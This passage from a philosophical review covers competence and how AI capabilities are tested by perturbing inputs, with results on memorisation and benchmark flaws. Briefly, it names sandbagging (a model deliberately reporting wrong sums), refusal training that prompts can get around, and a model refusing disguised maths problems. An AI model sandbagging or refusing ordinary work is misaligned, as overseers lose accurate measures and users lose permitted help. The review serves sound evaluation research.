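Their example is Fred, who is contemplating the floaters in his visual field, the small specks that drift across people's sight. He can't reliably tell at a glance how many there are if there are more than four, but he fancies himself a genius at it. Sixteen floaters appear, and by sheer luck he is inclined to think that there are sixteen. The fact that there are sixteen is part of his experience, but it doesn't give him a serious reason to believe it. Someone who could take in such numbers at a glance would have that reason,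 because her inclination, unlike Fred's, would come from competence.

Sylvan and Sosa generalise from this. A fact can exist without our having it as a reason, like evidence that no detective has found. They say that in basic cases, where we don't infer a belief from anything else, we have a fact as a reason only if it attracts us to the belief, this attraction manifests competence, and we can competently base the belief on the fact. The attraction can't get its competence from a further reason. If it did, we would need another competent attraction to explain how we came to have that reason, and so on without end. They conclude that competence explains how we have reasons, and that having reasons in turn explains why beliefs are justified.

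Sylvan and Sosa make a similar point about using reasons. In their example, Jones has evidence that strongly supports a theory because the theory would best explain it. But he reaches the theory by a wildly invalid deduction, and would have done so even if the evidence hadn't supported it. His belief fits his evidence, but he didn't form it for the good reason he had. Picking a reliable rule of inference at random wouldn't help either. Sylvan and Sosa say he lacks competence at inference.

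A philosopher who puts reasons first may deny that having a reason requires competence. Sylvan and Sosa consider a reply, based on Mark Schroeder's work, on which believing something is enough to have it as a reason. If the belief is incompetent, the person's other reasons will defeat the reason it provides. Fred would then have a reason, but one that counts for little.

Sylvan and Sosa answer that there may be no other reasons that defeat Fred's reason. Fred may have no evidence that he is bad at counting floaters, and may be so deluded about himself that his guess seems expert to him. They can agree that he has a weak reason, but they think his incompetence explains why it is weak, whether or not he knows he is incompetent. They also reply that describing the dispositions that give us reasons without using the word "competence", for example in purely psychological terms, would only describe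 what competence consists in.

The case against Schroeder's reply is strong, but there is another way to resist its conclusion. We could say that Fred isn't sensitive to the number of floaters, because he might just as easily have said sixteen if there had been fifteen. This explains what is wrong with him without mentioning competence or having reasons, so his case doesn't by itself refute the definition of competence as sensitivity to *facts*. Temp causes more trouble for that definition. To exclude him, we have to say that the match between his beliefs and the temperature must come from him in the right way, and it is hard to explain what that means except by saying that the match must manifest his competence.

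### Reasoning without a further reason

Competence might instead consist in having the right extra evidence. *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence* (Kearl 2023) discusses this idea as it applies to inference. Ed, an expert on birds, and Neil, a beginner, hear a song that sounds like a bird of prey. Neil concludes that the singer is one, while Ed concludes only that it is either a bird of prey or a mimic. One possible explanation is that Ed has background evidence that Neil lacks, namely that a song like this may come from a mimic.

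Kearl accepts that this works for much of what experts have learned. But he thinks some competences are *basic*, because we use them to acquire others and don't acquire them by reasoning. His main example is drawing general conclusions from repeated observations. Larry, Moe and Curly each see 99 black balls come out of an urn that holds 100, and each concludes that the last ball is black. Larry believes, with justification, that the first 99 balls make that conclusion probable. Moe's most trusted colleagues have convinced him, misleadingly, that the first 99 don't make it probable, but he draws the conclusion anyway.

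If competence at this kind of inference consisted in having Larry's extra belief, Moe would not be fully competent. Kearl finds this implausible, since Moe draws the conclusion that his observations do support. Kearl grants that Moe is not ideally rational, because Moe ignores what he believes about his evidence. Some readers may judge Moe more harshly, since he cannot explain why his trusted colleagues are wrong.

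Curly's case raises a problem even for someone who doesn't admire Moe. Curly has Larry's extra belief, but his colleagues have misled him about whether his observations *together with that belief* make it probable that the last ball is black. If he needs a further belief to correct this, he may need another belief about that one, and so on. Lewis Carroll made the same point in 1895 with a story in which Achilles keeps adding premises to an argument but never gets the Tortoise to accept the conclusion. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion without consulting another premise about whether to draw it.

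Kearl rejects the proposal to avoid the regress by counting Larry's disposition to reason well as part of his evidence. Kearl argues that the disposition would be idle evidence, because it doesn't make it any more likely that the last ball is black. Instead, it guides Larry in using the evidence he has. Kearl concludes that basic competence is a kind of knowing how to infer, and that this knowledge can give a person some justification even without a belief about how good the inference is.

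Kearl's argument targets the view that competence consists in *having* certain reasons, so it doesn't directly refute the view that competence consists in *responding* to them. But it does show that we can't explain every response to a reason by a further reason for responding that way. A similar regress would arise if being skilled at tennis required being skilled at acquiring knowledge about tennis, since that second skill would require a third, and so on. Stanley and Williamson avoid this regress by saying that skill is a disposition to know, without calling that disposition a competence.

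The thesis can survive both the trade-off and the dispute about priority if it says this:

*A success manifests a competence only if the performer's own capacities tracked the considerations that mattered for that performance, and this explains the success.*

Psychological sensitivity is enough to meet this condition. Someone who agrees with Löwenstein can add that understanding must have shaped those capacities, and someone who agrees with Stanley and Williamson can add that the capacities must produce knowledge. Dreyfus could accept the condition too, provided we don't call those considerations the expert's reasons. It still excludes Temp, who tracked nothing, and Ben, whose rook move followed his sponsor's taste. But it can't define competence, because we would need the idea of competence to say when a success comes from the performer's own capacities in the right way.

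## Testing an AI system by changing its inputs

If a success shows competence only when the performer tracked what mattered, a tester has to find out what the performer was tracking. For Temp, whose hidden helper made the room match his thermometer, opening a window would have been enough to find this out. Language models are easier to test this way than people, because a tester can ask a model hundreds of slightly different versions of a question, starting afresh each time, whereas a person would remember the earlier versions.

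Harding and Sharadin base their account of what AI systems can do, the *conditional analysis of model abilities*, on such changes. In its short version, a model has the *capability* (the usual word in AI evaluation for an ability) to do a task just when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also gives this short version.

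### What counts as the model

A language model has at its core a mathematical function that takes a list of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with this function, whatever hardware it runs on. The function can't hold a conversation by itself. It needs a tokeniser to cut the user's text into tokens, and a sampling procedure to turn the scores into probabilities and pick the next token. Companies often add filters that block certain outputs, instructions hidden from the user, and links to other programs. On this account, all of these are background conditions, like the lighting in the room where Kevin judges vases.

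The prompt is a background condition too. The problem, called the *query*, is separate from the text that presents it. For addition, the numbers 23 and 34 are a query, and "What is 23 + 34?" is one of many inputs a tester could make from it. A *prompting strategy* is any rule for turning queries into inputs.

Harding and Sharadin think the boundary is largely a matter of convention. They suggest that whatever stays the same in every evaluation can count as part of the model, and that a complicated program that chains together many language model calls may itself be a new model.

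The choice of which system to test affects what counts as help. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) considers a controller program that writes prompts for a language model, checks its drafts and decides whether to try again. A prompt written by the controller is part of the system's own work if the whole workflow is being tested, but outside input if only the language model is. People who disagree about whether "the model" solved a problem may just be talking about different systems.

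### Three requirements

In the crudest test, a researcher gives the model one query under one set of conditions and concludes that the model has the ability if the answer is right and lacks it if the answer is wrong. Harding and Sharadin use the faults of this test to motivate three requirements on any account of capabilities.

The account must count more reliable success as stronger evidence of the ability. Otherwise a program that picked every token at random would seem able to do anything it once got right.

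It must also separate *competence from performance*. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt, or asking the model to write out its steps, improves results on many tasks. Harding and Sharadin also cite a 2023 study by Mirchandani and colleagues, who significantly improved language models' results on a set of abstract puzzles by changing how the tokeniser split the input. In all these cases the function at the core stays the same, so it seems wrong to say that the model gained an ability.

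The last requirement is *non-coincidence*. An account should explain why accidental successes are not evidence of an ability, and give testers a way to identify them. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever she asks, then asks for 23 + 34 and gets the correct answer, 57. Another user tells it to answer everything with a random number between 50 and 60, asks for the same sum, and happens to get 57. Neither answer is evidence that the model can add.

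### Definitions that only count successes

A natural proposal is that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that people who build and test these systems mostly assume something like this. The proposal meets the first two requirements, since a model that fails with one prompt may still succeed with another. But it doesn't rule out coincidental success, because the model may succeed under those conditions by doing something other than the task.

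Some more recent definitions have the same gap. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability if the model's probability of solving it is above a threshold. A high threshold excludes lucky guesses, as intended, but it doesn't exclude memorised answers, which a model may give every time.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses a much weaker standard for capability, which is whether a correct answer is among the responses the model can generate at all. In practice, a single attempt must have a probability of success above some small threshold, typically between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. This standard is useful to someone who can generate many answers and check them, because a hundred attempts with a one in a hundred chance each have a 63% chance of including a correct answer. But by the one-in-a-thousand threshold, a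 program that guessed at random would be capable of adding two-digit numbers. The sum of two such numbers is always one of the 179 whole numbers from 20 to 198, so a random pick from these would be right once in 179 attempts on average.

Sunehag instead defines a system's capability by the results it can reach with a given amount of computation and limited outside information. This distinguishes a chess novice who needs a long calculation from an expert who sees the same thing almost immediately. It doesn't distinguish remembering from working out, since a system may reach a result by looking it up in a table of stored answers or by using a method. These definitions may be fine for their own purposes, but someone who wants to know whether a model is adding needs one that accounts for coincidence.

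### Attempts without intentions

Harding and Sharadin deal with it by adapting the older conditional analysis, on which someone can do a thing if they would do it if they tried. In their full definition, a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across queries:

*If being directed at the task best explains the model's output, then the output succeeds at the task.*

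The first half of the conditional stands in for trying. People can try to add because they can intend to, but it is controversial whether a language model intends anything. We can still explain an output by the end it is directed at, as when we say that a thermostat switches the heating on to keep the room warm. Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations always rest on something else, such as the thing's inner state or history. Harding and Sharadin don't need to settle this, because we can judge an explanation by its predictions either way. If the model gave 57 because it was adding, it should give 58 when the user changes 23 to 24, but if it gave 57 because the user told it to, it should give 57 again.

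They call a model's output an attempt when this condition is met, but say their argument doesn't depend on whether the model is really trying. The condition is comparative, so a model doesn't count as trying to add if some other activity, such as multiplying or producing random numbers, explains its outputs better. A model can still count as trying to add when it gets the sum wrong.

### Changing the numbers and changing the words

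In their behavioural test for an attempt, the output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. For addition, the numbers are relevant and the phrasing is not. In terms of the thesis about competence, the numbers are the right considerations. The table shows what we would expect for the three prompts.

| What the user wrote | First answer | After changing 23 to 24 | After changing "+" to "plus" | Attempt at addition? |
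|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sum | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| "Output 57", then the sum | 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| "Output a random number", then the sum | 57 | Probably another number | Probably another number | No |

The tester can check the rival explanations the same way. If the model is just repeating the number the user requested, its answer should change when the tester replaces 57 with another number, but not when the tester replaces the word "output" with "say".

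One rewording doesn't check the random numbers very well. If 50 and 60 are both allowed, there are eleven possible numbers, so the model has a one in eleven chance of giving 57 again. With two rewordings, the chance of giving 57 both times is one in 121.

A model can also pass both parts of the test without adding. A model that multiplied would answer 782, then 816 when 23 became 24, and 782 again after the rewording. It would pass, although multiplication is one of the rivals that Harding and Sharadin want to exclude. They do say that ruling out a rival requires a change that would affect the rival and the task differently. Here the tester needs to check how much the answer changed, since it should go up by one if the model is adding but by 34 if it is multiplying.

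The only changes that count are those the model could be given in use. If everyone who will use it writes in English, it doesn't matter how the model answers a French version of the question. A model that has memorised the answer to every question it will be given may therefore have an ability specific to that setting, like Kevin working for the auctioneer.

### The five steps

The full protocol is as follows.

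1. Decide what counts as success at the task, and collect many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Turn each query into an input and record the model's output.
4. Using a test chosen in advance, check whether each output is an attempt at the task, and throw away those that aren't.
5. Work out how often the remaining outputs succeed. If they do so reliably under at least one set of conditions, the model can do the task. If there is no such set, it can't.

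In an invented example, testers use prompt A to present 200 pairs of two-digit numbers for a model to add. They repeat each sum twice, once with the first number raised by one and once with different wording. For 23 + 34, the model answers 57, then 58, then 57 again, so they keep the first answer and count it as a success. For 41 + 18, it answers 58, then 59, then 58. Each answer is one too low, but the answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so they keep the first one and count it as a failure. For 62 + 15, it answers 77, then 78 for the larger sum, but 71 when they reword the question, so they discard the 77 even though it is correct.

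Suppose 150 of the 200 first answers (75%) are correct. The testers throw away 60 answers, 17 of them correct. Of the 140 that remain, 150 − 17 = 133 (95%) are correct. Someone who uses prompt A for sums like these can expect a correct answer about 75% of the time. The 95% estimates how often the model succeeds when it is actually adding, provided the test has identified those occasions correctly.

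With prompt B only ten answers remain. All ten are correct, but that is very little evidence that the success rate is above 95%. A model that succeeded 69.15% of the time would have a 0.6915¹⁰ = 2.5% chance of getting all ten right, and 2.5% is the cutoff for the lower end of the usual 95% interval. The interval for prompt B therefore runs from about 69% to 100%, compared with about 90% to 98% for prompt A. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming that a model has an ability when it tries on only a narrow range of queries, and suggest that it may then be better to look at its internal states.

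Trying many prompts and reporting only the best score can also overstate a system's success rate. Suppose the true success rate is 80% under each of twenty prompts, and each prompt is scored on ten answers. Any one prompt has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one of the twenty gets one is about 90%. The testers should run the winning prompt again on new sums before trusting its score.

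Harding and Sharadin would still let testers use each model's best prompt when comparing two models, because a prompt that suits one may hamper the other. Liang and colleagues, who designed the HELM evaluations in 2022, gave every model the same prompts because they saw prompts as part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin reply that what a model can do is a separate question from what its users can do with it.

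### What a failure shows

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that researchers who study language models almost always apply the distinction between competence and performance in the same direction. They are careful not to infer competence from success, but less careful about inferring incompetence from failure.

A model that refuses will usually give much the same reply whatever the details of the request, so its output fails the first part of the test. The testers discard that output, and it counts neither for nor against the ability. Companies often train models to refuse through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people's preferences between outputs guide further training. Harding and Sharadin think that this training mostly changes how often a model tries, not how well it does when it tries. The training alters the parameters relatively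 little, a small amount of further training can undo it, and some prompts get around it. Harding and Sharadin also recommend reporting how often a model tries, because users often care what it will do.

Perfect training of this kind would be a problem for Harding and Sharadin's definition. If no prompt could get the model to try to produce hate speech, we would probably say it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. This is like Lehrer's example of a man who can't bring himself to choose a red sugar ball. Harding and Sharadin say they could borrow Mandelkern and colleagues' reply and require that some suitable action be practically available. An action would be available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

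The model may also have had trouble with the form of the question. A tokeniser may cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the individual letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares mistakes about the letters of that word to a limit of perception, and argues that they don't support strong conclusions about the model's cognitive capacities. Other models can't answer in the format a test requires, but according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the probabilities they give to alternative answers may still show the relevant competence. Harding and Sharadin can readily accept such evidence, because they identify the model with the function that produces the scores. But testers should check these explanations where they can. If the model still miscounts the letters when testers put spaces between them, the tokeniser probably isn't the cause.

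Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. Suppose a model works out each sum correctly but always reports a number one higher. Its answers change with the numbers and stay the same when the wording changes, so the testers keep every answer and count it as a failure. If the model did this under every prompt they tried, they would wrongly conclude that it can't add. But an error that is always exactly one should make them suspicious, just as Kevin's score of zero out of forty showed he wasn't guessing. They could also train the model a little further. Harding and Sharadin think that if very little training makes a model succeed, that is indirect evidence that it already had the ability.

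Under this protocol, the conclusion that a model can't do a task is weaker than the conclusion that it can. One set of conditions is enough to show that it can, but showing that it can't would require ruling out every set, and the testers try only some of them.

### Prompts that contain the answer

Since succeeding under one good set of conditions is enough to show a capability, a tester could make a model look capable by putting the answer in the prompt. Harding and Sharadin reply that a model that repeats the answer isn't trying to do the task, so those outputs don't count. This reply works if the prompt always contains the answer 57, because the model will still answer 57 when the tester changes a 23 in the problem to 24.

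But a prompting strategy can be any rule for turning queries into inputs, including one that works out the sum. Suppose it adds "A calculator gives 57" to the question about 23 + 34, and "A calculator gives 58" to the question about 24 + 34. A model that copies the calculator will pass both parts of the test. To catch it, the testers need to change the calculator's figure but not the sum. If the figure is changed to 61 and the model answers 61, it is copying. Harding and Sharadin's reply therefore depends on the testers thinking of the right change, and they accept that excluding rigged conditions takes some work. Excluding them is especially hard when the model has memorized the answer and the company keeps its training data secret. Testers then usually give the model part of the answer and see whether it can supply the rest from memory.

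Some prompts help without giving the answer away. Harding and Sharadin think that solved examples work partly by showing the model which task to attempt, while having it write out its steps makes it more likely to succeed at that task. Sunehag gives the example of a prompt that identifies the faulty part of a program but not how to repair it. This counts as *assistance* because it reduces the work left to do. A system that succeeds with this hint has shown that it can repair a fault once someone has found it, and any claim about its ability should mention the hint.

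### Throwing away erratic answers

Many of the 60 discarded answers in the example may have been attempts at addition. A program guessing at random among the 179 possible sums would get about 0.3 of them right on average (60 × 1/179), but the model got 17 right. Unless it had some other fairly successful method, it was probably adding in many of these cases and the change of wording disturbed it. Some of the 43 wrong answers may then be real failures at addition that the testers have removed from its score.

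The 95% success rate depends heavily on the test's assumption that a change of wording will not disrupt someone who is really adding. If we count the 43 wrong answers as attempts but not the 17 correct ones, the model succeeded in 133 of 183 attempts, or 73%. If we count the 17 but not the 43, it succeeded in 150 of 157, or 96%.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, describe an alternative that keeps the erratic answers. In the simplest version,

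observed score = ability on the question + effect of the phrasing + random error.

Jo and Wilson assume that the effects of phrasing average out to zero across all natural phrasings of a question. The model's ability is then its average success across those phrasings. If it answers 62 + 15 correctly in six phrasings out of ten, it scores 0.6 for that question, whereas Harding and Sharadin's protocol would discard the answer. Jo and Wilson also discuss models from educational testing that include a *slip* probability, for someone who has the skills but gets the question wrong, and a *guess* probability, for someone who lacks them but gets it right. These models make it unnecessary to classify each answer as an attempt or a non-attempt. However, averaging may give full marks to a memorised answer, because the model may repeat it correctly however the question is worded.

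Repeating each task shows whether a model consistently fails some tasks or is just inconsistent. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an imaginary model that attempts ten tasks four times each. It solves nine of them every time and the tenth never, for a pass rate of 90%. That rate could fall to 60% because the model now solves six tasks every time and the other four never, or because it solves the same nine tasks on some attempts but none of them on all four. In the second case, it can still solve every task it could before, but not reliably.

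Harding and Sharadin's warning about small numbers of surviving answers only partly meets this objection, because 140 answers survived with prompt A. The most informative report would give both percentages and the number of answers discarded. The 75% matters more to someone who has to use the system as it is, and the 95% to someone who wants to know if a better prompt might improve it.

### Tasks where almost every change matters

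A tester can easily find an irrelevant change to make to an addition problem, but Harding and Sharadin concede that for some tasks, such as translation, every change to the input may be relevant. If a tester replaces "big" with "large" in an English sentence, a good French translation may or may not change. They also concede that it can be hard to tell how much rewording ensures that the model isn't relying on memory. Their only remedy for such cases is to look inside the model.

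They may be conceding slightly too much. A tester can keep the query, which is the sentence to be translated, and change "Translate this into French" to "Put this into French". That change is irrelevant by their definition. But passing this test only shows that the model treats the two instructions the same way, and gives little evidence about whether it is responding to the meaning of the sentence.

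Requiring the output to stay the same also doesn't suit translation, because a sentence usually has several good translations and a competent translator may give a different one each time. Someone would instead have to judge whether the meaning stayed the same, which would take much of the skill being tested.

### Abilities with the same outputs

Harding and Sharadin give an example of two abilities that no test of behaviour can separate: understanding language and merely being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. They accept that behaviour alone never settles what best explains an output, and propose that testers may have to intervene on the model's internal representations. Success could also be defined to include an internal condition, such as the model representing a particular property of the input.

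In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) doubts that internal evidence can yet do this for complex capabilities. Researchers have found mechanisms for fairly narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. He prefers an approach psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, which defines a capability by its relations to other capabilities and to tests. In research on people, for example, reasoning includes continuing a sequence such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and is associated with good working memory.

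This approach can supply more behavioural evidence than a single task does. Two models might translate a passage equally well, but only one might be able to answer questions about it or notice that the passage contradicts itself. Freiesleben points out that it is much easier to give many different tests to one language model than to a person. If two supposed abilities also produced the same results on all of those tests, it isn't clear that they would count as different on his approach. Harding and Sharadin could still say that they were different, but they would need evidence from inside the model to show which one it had.

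## What the tests have found: shortcuts, memorised answers and cheating

Researchers were testing AI systems by changing their inputs well before Harding and Sharadin gave a philosophical account of the practice. Some systems turned out to be like Kevin, who did well only on vases he had memorised or could sort by wear, while other systems did just as well when the questions changed.

### Two older results

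In the well-known paper *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied programs that judge whether one sentence *entails* another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. These programs were far smaller than today's language models. For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor", but "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".

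They suspected that the programs were answering "entails" whenever every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. In MNLI, the sentence pairs the programs had trained on, this shortcut gave the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261, so it worked 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 wrong answers, the first sentence contained a negation and the second did not. A program could handle those with another crude rule about words like "not".

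McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote a new test called HANS, with 30,000 pairs. The shortcut, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. They tried four programs, including BERT, which was then among the best at this task. All four did well on ordinary MNLI questions. On HANS, they were nearly always right where the shortcut works, but where it fails they scored below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have scored 50%.

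The separate scores for the two halves matter, because a program that always answers "entails" gets 50% on the whole test, the same as one that guesses at random. The scores near zero, like Kevin's zero out of forty, rule out guessing.

But BERT wasn't relying only on shared words. It always missed the difference between "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", but it was right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". Earlier work had also suggested that BERT could tell subjects from objects, and the programs did better once McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training data. So the experiment supports the claim that BERT, after training on MNLI, judged entailment largely by a shortcut, but it doesn't show that BERT was incapable of learning to do better.

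In the other case, reported by Harding and Sharadin, Kıcıman and colleagues tested GPT-4's causal reasoning in 2023 and found that it had largely memorised the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a public dataset for testing whether a program can tell which of two things causes the other. GPT-4's success on those pairs was therefore poor evidence that it could reason about causes, though it may have been able to, just as a student who has seen the exam paper may still know the subject. Kıcıman and colleagues also warned that a model may have memorised similar questions, which is harder to rule out because even a new question may resemble an old one.

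### Changing school mathematics problems

Many later experiments altered problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reviews several of them. In GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues generated new problems from templates and found that accuracy fell by up to 65% when they added one clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. When Chen and colleagues (2024) reordered premises that did not depend on each other, accuracy on deductive reasoning fell by more than 30%. Neither change should make a difference to someone who is working out the answer.

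Other explanations are possible when a model does worse on regenerated problems. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeats the GSM-Symbolic experiments to examine three: the drop may not be statistically significant, may depend on the prompt's format, or may come from larger numbers in the new problems.

All three are worth checking. Suppose a model solves 90% of such problems in the long run, and researchers give it 100 old ones and 100 new ones. Its score on each set will typically differ from 90% by about three points, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to eight points between the two sets. If the new problems use larger numbers, a model that really does the arithmetic may still make more mistakes, as people do.

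Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, separated the effects of memory and difficulty. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of American competition problems. Of these, 164 came from the part published for training models and 115 from the part reserved for testing them. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem. The original method still solves the simple version, though the answer is different. It no longer works on the hard version, which looks almost the same as the original problem.

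| Model | Original problems | Simple versions | Hard versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The results for MetaMath, a small model specialised in mathematics, illustrate memorising. On problems from the training part, its score fell from 32% on the originals to 7% on the simple versions. On problems from the testing part, its score rose from 5% to 8%. If the simple versions were just harder, it should have done worse on both parts.

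The stronger models' scores changed much less. Gemini's fell by five points on the training problems and rose by three on the others, but those changes represent only about eight and four problems. Huang and colleagues took the generally small drops as a sign of progress, since an earlier study found that other models lost more than half their accuracy when problems were changed in this way.

All the models did worse on the hard versions, but so would a good mathematician, because those versions need more advanced methods. The mistakes are therefore more informative than the scores. One original problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten at a round table, are sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a particular order, and the first must be sitting next to the second and the second next to the third.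 The three must therefore be in consecutive seats with the second presenter in the middle, which is a third as likely, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts, but in about three of its ten mistakes it had turned the problem back into the original one.

Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's mistakes and attributed about eight to memorisation of this sort. With a sample this small, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. But the mistakes suggest that a model can memorise a method as well as an answer, and then use it where it doesn't apply. Skilled people make such mistakes too, and Shepherd would probably see them as a drawback of responding automatically.

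Some test designers now alter problems before putting them in a test. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes how experts changed the numbers and the names of points in olympiad problems, or added irrelevant details, to make memorised answers useless. Some of these changes also made the problems more confusing, so comparing a model's scores on the old and new versions wouldn't by itself show how much the model had memorised.

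### How newer models do

Results vary greatly among models from late 2025 and early 2026. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of short Python programs from CRUXEval, a published test. They made ten new inputs for each of 684 programs and ran the programs to find the correct outputs.

| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Programs with every new input right |
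|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |

Gemini's results are good evidence that it can predict what these programs do, since it could not have got the new outputs right by repeating the published ones. The researchers also renamed the variables, which doesn't change the programs' output. Gemini still scored 98%, but GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 76%.

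Spiess and colleagues then tried a different prompt that told the models to consider data types and possible errors. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 76% on both the original and the new inputs, so the gap disappeared. It seems to have reached 99% only when the program, the input and the prompt were all exactly as published.

This is roughly what we would expect if GPT-5.2 had memorised many of the published answers and the familiar wording helped it recall them. But Spiess and colleagues don't establish the cause. They found that in about 4% of the cases GPT-5.2 had previously got right, the new prompt led it to predict an error that didn't occur. They also used each model's default settings, which may not give every model the same chance to work through a problem before answering. That might explain why GPT-5.2 did worse than the smaller GPT-5 Nano on new inputs, but not why it did so much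 better on the old ones.

The last column also shows that GPT-5.2's failures were clustered in certain programs. If it had an independent 79.6% chance of being right on every input, it would get all ten right for only about 10% of programs (0.796¹⁰), but it did so for 56%. It seems to handle many programs well and regularly get others wrong, so its average is a poor guide to how it will do on any particular program.

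The same experiment shows how easily testers can underestimate a model. Some inputs make a program stop with an error, but the original prompt asked only for the output. GPT-5.2 named the right error 15% of the time. After the researchers added an instruction and an example about errors, it was right 81% of the time, and Gemini rose from 49% to 98%. Most of the failures with the first prompt therefore came from how the researchers had set the task.

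*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, changing only how the questions were presented. It disguised them in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, mixing two problems together or writing the text back and forth across a grid. The prompt included instructions for undoing the disguise wherever the models needed them. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two smaller models that anyone can download.

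The small drops show that GPT-5.4 and Gemini don't need the usual layout. They don't rule out memory, because once a model has decoded the text, it has the original problem, whose answer was already public. The large drops are ambiguous too, since the models had to decode the text before they could start on the mathematics. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3 scored 16% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of the grid and about 1% when it ran up and down the columns. Gemini fell from 99% to 65%. The mathematics was the same, so these differences must come from the decoding.

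Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the strange text as an attempt to get around them. These refusals don't count as attempts at the problems under Harding and Sharadin's test, so the drop is very weak evidence about Claude's mathematical ability.

Ordinary typing mistakes can lower a model's score more than an elaborate disguise does. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 percentage points in Thinking mode, on a sample of 100 questions. The drop was smaller in standard mode, so extra reasoning didn't make up for the errors. But unlike a reversible disguise, a typing mistake can destroy information. If it turns one word into another, even a careful reader may be unable to tell what the question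 was.

Other changes have had almost no effect. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly worked solutions with steps missing or added. GPT-5.2 and two Claude 4.5 models scored 98% or 99% with or without the changes, so they evidently don't need the supplied steps to be intact. But scores this high may mean that the problems were easy enough for the models to solve without using the steps at all.

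### Benchmarks that reward memory

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. Memorisation is especially hard to rule out when the questions and answers are on the internet, as they are for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. Its 500 problems come from bug reports in public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests.

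OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers checked each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name, `get_annotation`, that the problem never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

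The auditors chose problems that o3 found difficult, so the 59% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are still 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

A model may fail a faulty problem even if it can fix the bug, and if it passes, there is reason to suspect that it relied on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that the project had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

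OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models over up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the essential code of one fix from a fragment of the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave exact details of another fix from little more than the problem's ID. These selected examples show that the models could recall the fixes, but not that they relied on memory whenever they passed. OpenAI found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but it didn't estimate how much of the 80.9% is due to this.

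OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some had the same faults as before, and others had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

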